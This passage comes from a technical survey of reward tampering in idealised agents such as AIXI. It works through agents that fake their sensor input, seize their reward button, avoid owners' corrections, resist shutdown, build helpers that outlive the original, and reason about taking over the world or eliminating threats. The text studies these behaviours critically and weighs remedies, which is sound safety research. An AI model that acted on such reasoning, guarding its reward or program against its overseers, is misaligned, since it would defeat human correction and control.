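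Hibbard acknowledges that if the world were fully deterministic, an agent that had learned it perfectly would have no further need to observe it. He also states that he has shown the absence of self-delusion only in examples and has not proved it for a broad class of agents.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the change of goal with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. A reward-maximizer would enter the machine, while an agent that cares about the state of the world would not. They also note that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion, because the state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors. To avoid this, a designer has to define the utility in terms of the rest of the world.

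Defining a utility in terms of the agent's model is hard because the designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can refer to it directly. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility is impossible. The physical world is between these extremes, so he suggests giving the agent descriptions, pictures or recordings of the things that matter, which it matches to structures in its model. His paper assumes that an algorithm can do this matching. If nothing matches, the agent fails or continues to search.

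A wrong match might be worse than no match. The robot's model could represent dirt on the floor, dark patches in the camera image and the output of the program that reads the image. All three normally change together, so a set of labelled pictures might fit any of them. If the robot matches "clean floor" to the image, the photograph is worth 1 again. This is the ambiguity that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe, with examples in place of rewards.

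The match may also fail later, as the model improves. Demski and Garrabrant call it an "ontological crisis" when an agent discovers that the things its goal refers to do not exist in the form the goal assumes. For example, a robot that learned to describe its surroundings as molecules would have to work out which arrangements of molecules count as dirt.

### Learning a utility function from reward

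The main convenience of reward is that the owner only has to express how satisfied she is. Specifying a utility function by hand gives this up. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 design, value reinforcement learning, tries to keep it by having the agent use rewards to learn an unknown utility function $u^*$ over states of the world.

In their model, the owner sees the state $s$ and gives it the reward $u^*(s)$. The agent receives

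$$r=d_s(u^*(s))$$

where $d_s$ is any distortion that the sensors introduce in that state. Working sensors leave the reward unchanged. If the robot has fixed its reward at 1, $d_s$ turns every reward into 1.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that it will receive reward $r$ in state $s$, including the effects of any tampering. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and from this follows $C(r\mid s)$, the probability that the true utility of $s$ is $r$. After receiving a reward, the agent estimates the state's utility by averaging over the utility functions that are still plausible:

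$$\hat u(s,r)=\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

The value of an action is the average of this estimate over the states and rewards that the action might bring:

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r \hat u(s,r)\,B(r\mid s)$$

This formula alone does not prevent wireheading. When the agent receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. Its new estimate of the state's utility is therefore always $r$, and $V(a)$ equals the expected reward.

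Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess-playing agent, but their numbers also fit the cleaning robot. The robot can keep its dust in the bag, which has a utility of 0, or empty the bag onto a flower bed. The owner considers this a mess with probability 2/3 (utility −1) and fertilizer with probability 1/3 (utility +1).

| Action | Value without a constraint | Allowed with the constraint? |
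|---|---|---|
| Keep the dust, sensors intact | 0 | Yes |
| Empty the bag, sensors intact | −1/3 | Yes |
| Empty the bag, reward fixed at 1 | 1 | No |

Without a constraint, the robot fixes its reward at 1 and empties the bag. That reward then counts as proof that the owner wanted fertilizer, so the robot has falsified its evidence to indicate a goal it has already achieved.

The constraint allows an action only if

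$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might bring about. If the robot fixes its reward at 1, it is certain to receive 1, so $B$ is 1. Its beliefs about the owner give that reward a probability of only 1/3. The two numbers differ, so the constraint rules the action out.

For all allowed actions, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

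The agent no longer maximizes the reward it receives. It still learns from that reward, but it can't expect an action to shift its beliefs in a direction it has chosen. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. The agent gets evidence about the milk from what it sees, not from its decision to look. A self-deluding agent would hold a picture of milk in front of its eyes while looking.

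The designer doesn't have to list every way of tampering, or even recognize a tampered state. This is an advantage over a score that has to exclude photographs and smeared lenses one by one. But the constraint compares only probabilities, so it allows distortions that leave them unchanged. If mess and fertilizer were equally likely, a device that swapped +1 and −1 would satisfy the constraint, and the robot would learn the opposite of what its owner thinks. The robot would have no incentive to install the device, though something else might.

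Everitt and Hutter appear to be mistaken in saying that the swap also passes at odds of 2 to 1. A robot that emptied the bag with the swap in place would expect a reward of +1 with probability 2/3, but its beliefs about the owner give that reward a probability of 1/3, so their definition excludes the swap. In their experiment, a sign reversal also usually failed the test because the prior was not symmetrical.

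In the 20-state experiment, the reward-maximizer always chose a falsified reward of 3. The constrained agent considered ten possible utility functions and had to work out $C$ from $B$. Everitt and Hutter gave it two states in which the sensors were known to be intact. Each state supplied one equation for each of the seven possible rewards, and two well-chosen states were enough to determine all ten probabilities. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed only states with intact sensors, so the agent pursued real utility.

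The result depends on these trusted states, so the cleaning robot's owner would have to identify some situations in which nothing interferes with the reward. If she were wrong, the robot would form mistaken beliefs about what she wants. Everitt and Hutter don't know how well the method works when $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately, or whether universal priors over environments and utility functions could be made consistent. Their theorem also covers only one action and one reward, whereas AIXI plans over many cycles.

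### Changing the reward function or its inputs

The photograph gives false input to the program that issues the reward. The robot could also edit the program to send a reward of 1 for every floor. Everitt and colleagues treat these as separate problems and describe designs meant to prevent each. They use causal diagrams to show which incentives the designs remove.

Their first remedy against editing is to judge future states by the reward function in force now. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function's settings in cycle $t$, an ordinary agent in cycle $k$ maximizes the first of these sums, and the redesigned agent maximizes the second:

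$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The edited program would send 1 for a dirty floor. But the robot evaluates its plans with the present program, which would send 0, so it gains nothing by editing the program.

Owners also edit reward functions, usually to correct them. Suppose the robot's program rewards it only for cleaning the hall, and the owner wants to add the kitchen. If the robot considers that the new program will guide its later actions, it has a reason to avoid her, because those actions will serve the current program less well. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if the current program will guide all its actions. That robot has no reason to avoid the update, and cleans the kitchen once it arrives.

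In two other designs, the agent learns what the owner intends. A direct learner maximizes the intended reward function and treats the owner's instructions as evidence about it. A counterfactual agent maximizes the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the owner and waiting.

The earlier grid world with rocks and diamonds shows how the designs differ. In this version, the reward function mistakenly favours rocks at first, and the user corrects it if the agent steps on the user's square.

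| Design | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes received reward | Makes rocks and diamonds both count as +1 and delivers both |
| Uses the current function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and delivers rocks |
| Uses the current function and ignores changes to it | Does not avoid the user, and delivers diamonds |
| Learns the intended function directly | Visits the user as soon as possible, then delivers diamonds |
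| Uses the counterfactual function | Predicts the user's correction and delivers diamonds |

The second design never tampers to get a higher reward, but it keeps the original mistake permanently. It may still be suitable when the reward function is more likely to be damaged by accident than to need correction.

The direct learner needs a rule for how likely each instruction is, given what the owner intends. The designer has to supply this rule because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the rule from experience. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Even with a good rule, the agent has an incentive to obtain more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user forcefully.

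The counterfactual agent does not need such a rule if it can learn how the owner updates the program and predict what she would have done under the harmless policy. But it may ignore a correction that she would not have made under that policy. For example, if the robot breaks a vase and the owner then adds a rule about vases, the robot may ignore the rule because she would not have added it if the robot had only waited beside her.

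None of these designs stops the robot from using the photograph, because an unedited program can still receive a false image. Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is the history-based score, which they identify with Dewey's observation-utility agent. The other is Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on the agent's beliefs, so the robot gets no reward for a photograph it knows it hung up.

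The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose a model represents 90 percent confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining it represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability of "clean" would reward the robot for dirty floors. The robot might try to prevent changes to its model, unless it plans as if the current model will remain in use. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that plans this way has no incentive to influence its future model, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

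A robot could combine the two kinds of remedy by evaluating its beliefs with its current reward function and ignoring future changes to both the function and the model. Under the stated assumptions, neither kind of tampering would help it reach its goal.

These assumptions may fail in practice. For example, the robot might change its reward function to convince other agents that it would cooperate, if they could read the function. Everitt and colleagues also leave open how to specify a good reward function. Their designs remove the incentive to edit a program that rewards only the hall, but don't make it a good program. The arguments concern optimal behaviour, and the paper leaves practical algorithms, and tests of them where tampering is possible, to later work.

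### AIXI with any utility function

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI itself to goals other than reward. In their version, a utility function $u$ scores the whole history, and percepts may consist of observations alone. For histories of a fixed length, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is

$$V=\sum_h u(h)\cdot P_\pi(h)\cdot P_\nu(h)$$

The two probabilities mean the same as in the earlier formula for summed reward. If $u(h)$ is the sum of the rewards in $h$, the agent is ordinary AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter state that their definition also covers earlier proposals, including utility functions proposed by Hibbard and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents.

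For infinite histories, an integral replaces the sum, and $u$ must be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of the history determines the score as closely as one likes. Wyeth and Hutter show that a best policy then exists. Continuity excludes goals such as the reward of $1-1/t$, which grows for as long as the agent waits.

A general utility function also has to assign values to histories that end. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing percepts, which can be interpreted as the agent's death. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. With weights that halve every cycle, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Summed reward stops accumulating when the history ends. If the cleaning robot's goal is a clean floor,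 its designer has to decide whether a clean floor still counts after the robot has broken down.

Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The agent would then score an unfinished history by its worst possible continuation. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, this gives ordinary AIXI the same values as before, because the worst continuation brings no further reward. They don't claim that ignorance justifies such pessimism in general.

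Whichever interpretation the designer chooses, a history contains only actions and percepts. If $u$ depends on the percepts alone, the earlier argument about maximum reward still applies, except that the agent seeks the highest-scoring series of percepts instead of the highest reward. A robot that gives high scores to images of clean floors still hangs up the photograph, even if its percepts contain no reward.

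A utility function that also depends on actions can treat the photograph differently from cleaning, but an action in AIXI is only a command. The command to raise an arm may dust a shelf in one room and cover the camera in another. To score the command correctly, the utility function has to depend on what probably happened to the floor, given the whole history. Hibbard's utility function does this. It is still a function of the history, because the agent calculates the probabilities of hidden states from its actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter's framework allows such a function, but the designer still has to specify what a clean floor is and how to recognize one in a model.

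Any utility function of this kind can depend on the floor only through the robot's percepts. So, as with summed reward, every policy has the same value in a real house as in a perfect simulation of it. But the robot can distinguish two histories that end with the same image, one in which it cleaned the floor and one in which it hung up a photograph.

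## Would an agent outside its world defend its source of reward?

In the 90-cycle example, the parcel-sorting robot seized its reward button and kept it permanently. In practice, its owners would probably try to take the button back. Reward seizure involves both taking control of the source of reward and using resources to keep that control, and an agent may be able to do the first but not the second.

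With 1,000 cycles left, honest work in that example was worth 800, and seizure with permanent control was worth 891. Suppose instead that in every cycle after a successful seizure, the owners have a 1 percent chance of recovering the button, after which they send no more reward. The robot then keeps the button for about 100 cycles on average, so seizure is worth only about 90. Seizure beats work only if the robot can defend the button well enough to keep the owners' chance of recovering it below about 1 in 4,500 per cycle.

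### The resource argument

Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent may come to treat the reward signal itself as its goal, rather than what the signal was meant to report. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (Cohen and Hutter, The Conversation, 2022) describes such an agent, whose reward is a number that a camera sees. Once the agent controls the number, it still has to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. More energy can always reduce these risks, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

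The argument's three main premises are that the agent has a long horizon, that there is always some chance something will interrupt its reward, and that more resources always reduce that chance a little.

The effect of the horizon is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent that controls its button receives a reward of 1 now and in every later cycle until an interruption, and 0 afterwards. The chance of an interruption is $q$ per cycle, and the discount is $\gamma$. The value is then

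$$V=1+\gamma(1-q)+\gamma^2(1-q)^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

| Risk of interruption per cycle | Value with a discount of 0.99 | Value with a discount of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 1.980 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 1.998 |
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | 1.9998 |
| 0.00001 | 99.9 | 1.99998 |
| 0 | 100 | 2 |

Cutting the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the value from about 50 to 91 at a discount of 0.99, but only from 1.98 to 2.00 at a discount of 0.5. The agent with the lower discount gives a reward ten cycles away about a thousandth of the weight of a reward now, so it gains almost nothing by protecting its later rewards. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen agrees that an agent that cares only about its next five rewards, or discounts steeply, should not behave as the argument predicts.

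### When would the agent stop spending?

Each further tenfold cut in risk adds less value than the last, but it always adds some. Cohen says in the interview that people feel it is bad to use up energy, but that it is unclear how to build that feeling into an agent that only maximizes reward. Such an agent would build a defence against comets, for example, if doing so raised its chance of a million years of maximal reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$.

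The agent stops making improvements when the next one would lose more reward than it gains. Suppose that each tenfold cut in risk takes one cycle, during which the agent receives no reward. At a discount of 0.99, the cut from 0.01 to 0.001 adds about 40 and the next one about 8, both well above the reward of 1 that the agent gives up for each cut. The cut from 0.0001 to 0.00001 adds less than 0.9, so the agent stops at a risk of 1 in 10,000. At a discount of 0.999 it continues until the risk is 1 in a million, and at 0.5 it never starts. In this example, the agent stops when the risk is roughly $(1-\gamma)^2$.

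If using resources to protect its reward does not reduce that reward, the agent stops only when it runs out of resources or cannot lower the risk any further. An agent whose button already sends a reward of 1 in every cycle has no other use for energy, so this case may be close to the one Cohen and Hutter have in mind.

The premise that resources always help is the hardest to defend. A second comet shield might add nothing to the first, and some risks may never fall below a certain level, however much energy the agent uses. Large projects can also go wrong and damage what they were meant to protect. Cohen says that an agent almost certain of maximal reward forever would become wary of doing things nobody has done before, such as taking its own computer apart. The same caution would apply to building an untested fortress. For these reasons, the agent might stop well before it had used all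 the energy on Earth, although it could still keep the rest in reserve against unforeseen dangers.

### Could people or other agents stop it?

An agent that wants all the energy may not be able to get it, so Cohen makes two more assumptions, in addition to the four used to argue that the agent would test its reward signal. One is that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably take over the world, unless some theoretical argument rules that out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat a less capable opponent in any contest that can be won.

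In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives a 15 percent chance that the first assumption fails for at least a tenth of extremely advanced agents, and a 5 percent chance that the second fails for at least a hundredth. These are his own judgements, which he describes as deliberately optimistic, and no experiment supports them. He suggests making the first assumption fail by shutting the agent and its operator in a sealed room and ending the session if anything threatens the seal.

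Cohen doesn't expect an agent at human level to attempt a takeover. People would notice and switch it off, so the attempt would be a poor way to collect reward. This agrees with the calculation for the parcel-sorting robot, which should keep working if it expects to lose the button. But the same reasoning means that a weak agent's good behaviour is little evidence of how it will behave once it can defend what it takes.

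The interviewers asked whether other advanced agents could act as guards. Cohen thinks they could not if they wanted to control their own rewards. The strongest agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all the guards, who would have no reason to refuse. Two equally strong agents could also cooperate, since a single comet defence would protect both of their reward signals. When an interviewer proposed giving one agent the goal of thwarting the other, Cohen replied that the balance between them would be unstable. For example, if both could act only by advising people, the first to win people's trust would gain a huge advantage.

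This reply is weaker if the guards have short horizons or don't maximize reward. Even a reward-maximizing guard would have to believe the offer. An agent that can secure everyone's reward can presumably break its promise later, and a guard that plans ahead would consider this.

### What would AIXI defend?

The resource argument concerns advanced agents in general. For AIXI, it matters on which side of the boundary a threatened object lies.

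The button, the cable and the input device are part of the environment and determine AIXI's rewards. AIXI can learn that a person with wire cutters threatens them, and with a long enough horizon it has reason to keep that person away. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger likewise expects AIXI to neutralize anyone who might stop it from pressing the button. AIXI also has reason to protect its camera and arm, because it needs accurate observations and working motors to guard the rest.

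The computer that runs AIXI differs from the reward cable because AIXI's policy is, in Wyeth and Hutter's words, "fixed and not overwritten" by anything in the environment. AIXI can represent exactly the danger that an engineer will cut the cable. If the engineer plans to rewrite AIXI's program instead, AIXI can at most foresee that its arm will stop obeying commands, or that its percepts will change or end.

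This may leave a gap in AIXI's defences, but probably a small one. The computer and the end of the reward cable are likely to be in the same casing, so a fence around one also protects the other. An agent that expects its arm to fail after the engineer's visit has a reason to keep the engineer out, even if it misunderstands why the arm would fail.

The defence might also continue after the agent is turned off. Cohen considers an off-switch that an agent cannot conceive of anyone pressing. The agent would not resist the switch, but it might still prepare for lost communications by building a helper that can act alone. If someone then turned off the original agent, the helper would keep guarding the reward channel of a computer that was no longer running.

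### The anvil problem

If AIXI doesn't understand that its choices depend on its computer, it might destroy the computer by accident. Critics call this the anvil problem, after the suggestion that a robot running AIXI could drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Bensinger, following Yudkowsky, presents the problem in his dialogue.

What AIXI expects after the impact depends on what it has learned. In Bensinger's examples, if all its percepts have come from a laboratory, it probably expects to keep seeing it. If it knows its lens gets gritty, it might think smashing the camera will give it a clearer view. It might even expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body is gone.

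An agent that already controls its button and receives 1 in every cycle can't gain anything from the anvil, and it would lose reward under any hypothesis where the impact damages the button. The problem is therefore more serious for an agent that still earns less than the maximum, as AIXI does before it seizes its reward. An agent in control could still carelessly destroy its computer if it saw no risk to its reward, for instance by using the casing as building material.

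### Can rewards teach AIXI to stay away?

Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, proposes training AIXI to avoid danger by having a person lower its reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil and raise it as it moves away from a volcano. Xia argues that AIXI doesn't have to understand death to avoid actions it associates with low reward. AIXI generalizes extremely well, so after learning to avoid eight deadly things, it should recognize a ninth.

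Bensinger objects that this teaches AIXI to avoid small, temporary punishments, while the real loss is permanent. Suppose a robot earns 0.8 per cycle, has 100 cycles left, and doesn't know whether a heap of reward lies at the bottom of a cliff. If the heap exists, jumping would earn the robot 1 in every cycle, a gain of 20. If there is no heap, the robot expects a punishment of 2 and then a return to earning 0.8 per cycle. It jumps if it puts the probability of a heap above about 9 percent. A robot that expected no reward after a fruitless jump would risk losing 80, and would jump only if the probability were above 80 percent.

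A punishment therefore has to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn. Bensinger warns that fear of the punishment might then dominate everything the agent does. Xia thinks this would still be much closer to what the trainers want, but Bensinger doubts that people can keep AIXI expecting a punishment that would never come. Some jobs also require the agent to use judgement near danger. Trainers can keep a robot that studies cancer away from every cliff, but they can't do this with a robot that rescues mountain climbers.

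Xia also suggests changing AIXI's beliefs by deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death. Bensinger replies that designers would have to list every series of camera images that might come just before death. Designers could instead start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it feared returning there if its body broke. He doubts that this false belief would stay contained, because it might frighten AIXI away from harmless things, or AIXI might eventually work out that the hell was only a room where its makers once put it.

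Another reply is that many people have believed in an immaterial soul, and nearly all of them have still avoided dangers such as falling rocks. But people also feel pain, which warns them of injuries long before they understand their bodies. Designers could give AIXI something similar by connecting pressure and temperature sensors to its reward, so that it could learn to avoid damage before it knew what the signals meant. This is Xia's training with a circuit in place of the trainer, so it works even when nobody is watching. However, AIXI would have a motive to disconnect the sensors, just as it has a motive to seize the button.

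### Recomputing past commands

Another approach changes how AIXI interprets its history. In *Anvil Problem*, Fox reports an argument that carefully redefining AIXI's "off-policy" behaviour may solve the problem in practice. Off-policy behaviour is what an agent does after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. Damage to AIXI's memory or program produces such histories, and the original definition does not specify how AIXI should continue from them.

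The simplest extension treats the recorded actions as given and doesn't try to explain them. AIXI is then like a player who takes over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly. The player learns nothing about the game's rules from the fact that the friend chose bad moves. If engineers disturb AIXI's computer and cause it to make poor choices, AIXI later learns only that those choices had poor results, not that there was a disturbance.

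The alternative is for AIXI to ignore the recorded actions and work out from its percepts what it would have commanded:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's own policy, $e_t$ is the percept in cycle $t$, and $a^*_t$ is the recomputed command. AIXI recomputes its first command, uses that command and the first percept to recompute the second command, and repeats this up to the present cycle. If a camera shows that the arm moved left when the recomputed command was to move right, AIXI has evidence that something interfered. This is the second kind of history in the earlier example of the technician's magnet, where one trial was enough to reveal the damage.

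If the tampering replaces the agent's commands according to some computable rule, the method guarantees that the recomputing agent receives every series of percepts with the same probability as an undamaged AIXI whose environment contains that rule. It can therefore deal with a disturbed program as well as AIXI deals with a faulty motor.

For the agent to learn to avoid the anvil, engineers must also disturb the computer in small, reversible ways while it watches. The agent can then find a physical rule that connects changes in the computer to changes in its commands. This rule predicts that a falling anvil would permanently disrupt the commands and perhaps end all future reward, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid it.

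This reply seems better than training by punishment, because the agent learns about the damage itself rather than what its trainers dislike. But the guarantee requires an intact record of past percepts, which a real magnet might also erase. The agent also still believes its true commands come from outside the world. It can recognize that an anvil would interfere with them, but it is an open question whether it could learn the value of a faster computer. An approximation of this agent might treat its earlier, poorer choices as interference and conclude that more computing power reduces that interference, but nobody has proved this.

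### Death as missing probability

In one sense, AIXI can conclude that it will die, although Bensinger says it cannot. Some programs among its hypotheses eventually stop producing percepts, so its probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

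Suppose AIXI considers what would happen after the anvil lands. Programs with 70 percent of the weight stop producing output at the impact, and the rest continue to output images of the laboratory. The probabilities of all possible next percepts then add up to 0.3, and the estimated chance of death is the remaining 0.7.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximizer values every policy exactly as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. No designer has to choose this zero, because a percept that never arrives adds nothing to the sum of rewards, which has the same effect as adding 0.

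AIXI can therefore avoid the anvil without a concept of its own computer, if it gives enough weight to programs that stop at the impact. It still can't represent damage that changes its policy while the percepts continue.

### Why does the sign of the rewards matter?

If death counts as a reward of 0, whether an agent seeks or avoids it depends on whether the other rewards are above or below 0. Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided that another action offers some reward. If all rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

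Suppose the robot can work for ten more cycles, earning a reward of 0.8 per cycle, or jump off a cliff. Working is worth 8 and jumping 0, so it works. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, working earns a reward of −0.2 per cycle and is worth −2. Jumping is still worth 0, so the robot jumps. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged because it lowers the value of every policy equally, but here it does not lower the value of death.

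The change also affects how the robot defends a button it has seized. With rewards from 0 to 1, it loses up to 1 per cycle whether the owners recover the button or end its percepts by switching it off, so it has reason to resist both. With rewards from −1 to 0, the button gives 0 in every cycle and being switched off also counts as 0, so the robot has no reason to prevent a shutdown. It would still lose up to 1 per cycle if the owners recovered the button and sent −1. If it couldn't remove that risk, it would do better to end its percepts itself.

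Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could be a safeguard, because an agent that became capable enough to threaten people would destroy itself first. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that designers would need to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself. Otherwise it might use people or equipment to make its destruction more certain.

### Survival makes AIXI overconfident

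An agent that doesn't know its environment can also come to underestimate its risk of dying, because it never observes its own death. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to two environments that are identical except that one kills the agent with probability 0.1 in every cycle and the other never does. At first AIXI puts its chance of dying in the next cycle at 5 percent. Each further percept is only 0.9 times as probable in the dangerous environment as in the safe one, so after 20 cycles the dangerous environment's weight has fallen to about 11 percent, and AIXI's estimate is about 1 percent. If the dangerous environment is the real one, the true chance is still 10 percent.

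Martin and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If AIXI survives indefinitely in a risky environment that a program can compute, its estimated chance of dying falls towards 0, whatever the true chance is. The estimate applies only to the actions AIXI takes. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is harmless and may go on believing that it would die.

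AIXI would therefore do too little to protect itself from dangers it has survived by luck. It need not make the same error when defending the button, because when the owners recover the button and send low rewards, AIXI receives those rewards and can learn from them.

### Is the missing probability really a chance of death?

In their paper on utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. AIXI has to include programs that stop producing output, because no algorithm can identify and remove them all. Such a program may stop only because it is stuck in an endless calculation that has nothing to do with the agent's death. The missing probability might then show only that some of AIXI's programs have stopped making predictions.

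One remedy is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. AIXI would then never expect to die, and adding a constant to every reward would no longer change its choices. Wyeth and Hutter instead propose treating the missing probability as ignorance and scoring an unfinished history by its worst possible continuation.

Their example of the safe action and the risky one shows how much depends on this choice. Always choosing the safe action, which gives 1 per cycle, was worth 1. The risky action gives 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. If the end counts as death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, because the weights of successive cycles are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on:

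$$2\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac18+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23$$

If it counts as ignorance, the result depends on which rewards are possible. The only rewards in the example are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives 1 in every later cycle. Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy is then worth more than 2/3. Its exact value is 4/3, since the agent always gets at least 1 per cycle and sometimes gets 2. The agent now prefers the risky policy.

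Subtracting 2 from every reward shows how each reading responds to a change of sign.

| How the agent treats the missing probability | Rewards of 1 and 2 | Rewards of −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| As death | Safe 1, risky 2/3 | Safe −1, risky 0 |
| As ignorance, with the worst continuation | Safe 1, risky 4/3 | Safe −1, risky −2/3 |

In the first row, the change of sign reverses the agent's choice. In the second, it lowers both values by 2 and the choice stays the same. But the second agent's choice depends on which rewards are listed as possible. If the designers add 0 to that list in the original example, even though the environment never sends it, the worst continuation gives 0 in every later cycle. The risky policy is then worth 2/3 again, and the agent returns to the safe one.

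## Which conclusions change when the agent's own code is part of the world?

AIXI can foresee that an engineer will cut its reward cable, but not that the engineer will rewrite its program. In the second part of their paper on delusion boxes, Ring and Orseau remove this limit by letting the environment read and change the program. They conclude that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then behaves like an agent that aims only to survive. Other theorists have dropped the fixed channel between agent and environment, or let the agent predict its own actions, and these changes affect different parts of the argument about reward seizure.

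### A program that the environment can rewrite

In this version, each action has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and the program the agent proposes to run in the next cycle. The environment returns an observation and the program the agent will actually run, which may be the proposed one or a replacement. A device outside the world still executes that program at unlimited speed, so the agent never runs short of computing power.

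Where AIXI's formula takes the maximum over later actions, Ring and Orseau put whatever the next program would do. In simplified notation, the value of action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,\,c}\rho(o,c\mid h,a)\,\bigl[\,w\,u(h')+v(h',c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $c$ is the program the environment returns, and $h'$ is the history at the end of the cycle. The cycle has weight $w$ and utility $u(h')$, and $c(h')$ is the action that $c$ would choose.

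AIXI accepted the offer from the technician with the magnet, but an agent that uses the new formula and knows what the magnet does refuses it. This agent takes into account the choices the damaged machine would make, so it values accepting at 3.5 and refusing at 7.5. It has the same kind of reason to avoid dropping an anvil on its own computer.

### When does a reward-seeker only want to survive?

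Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in every cycle in which its program is the original one and 0 otherwise. They argue that the best reward-seeking policy is the same as the best survival policy in a special case with these conditions:

- The agent already knows its environment.
- It has a delusion box that can send a reward of 1 in every cycle.
- The environment can replace its program only with a "simpleton", which always takes the same ordinary action and makes the box send 0.
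- Falsifying the reward hides nothing, because the rest of the percept still carries all the information from the inner environment, including the true reward.
- Both agents give equal weight to the same number of future cycles.

The argument has two halves. While its program is intact, an optimal reward-seeker sets the box to send 1, so its reward is 1. And if the reward is 1, the program must be intact, because the simpleton only ever receives 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's utility is 1, and two agents with the same utilities and the same horizon make the same choices. (The argument matches each reward to the previous cycle's program, while the survival agent scores the current one, so the two might still differ at the very edge of the horizon.)

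The box matters because it lets the agent protect its program without giving up any reward. Suppose the parcel-sorting robot has 100 cycles left, and that spending one cycle checking the door lowers the chance of an engineer replacing its program by one in a thousand. A robot that earns 0.8 per cycle by sorting gives up 0.8 to check the door and gains at most 0.08 in expected reward, so it keeps sorting. A robot with the box receives 1 per cycle whether it sorts parcels or checks the door, so it checks the door to lower the chance of its program being replaced.

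The equivalence also requires the replacement to receive less reward than the original. If the engineer's new program also set the box to 1, the reward-seeker would have no reason to keep the engineer out, while the survival agent still would have one. The reward-seeker also has no reason to protect its program if rewards range from −1 to 0, because the box's best setting is then 0, which the simpleton gets anyway. Martin and colleagues found the same dependence on the range of rewards for an agent that can die.

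In LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, someone offers an agent more reward than it could get in any other way, on condition that it modifies itself so that it can only repeat a default action. A reward-seeker accepts and a survival agent refuses. Nobody can make that offer to an agent with a delusion box, because it already gets the maximum reward.

Ring and Orseau's proof covers only an agent that knows its environment. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but they show that a learning survival agent stops exploring in some environments. In their example, one action deletes the agent's program for one cycle before the environment restores it. Once the agent gives this possibility enough weight, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless.

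"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" says in its abstract that, "under reasonable circumstances", a reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. "Reasonable" seems a little generous for a world with two possible programs. A general tendency toward self-preservation is more believable than the exact equivalence. An agent that can give itself the maximum reward without losing anything has little left to do except protect whatever makes this possible, including its own program.

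The results differ for the other three agents from the first part of the paper. The goal-seeker has to blind itself to use the box, which is dangerous when something may rewrite its program. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction-seeker has the same difficulty, since it must watch the world to stay alive but makes prediction errors while it watches. The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, because it needs its intelligence to keep learning. But it doesn't reduce to a survival agent, since an intact program doesn't guarantee that the next percept will teach it anything.

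### Would an agent change its own goal?

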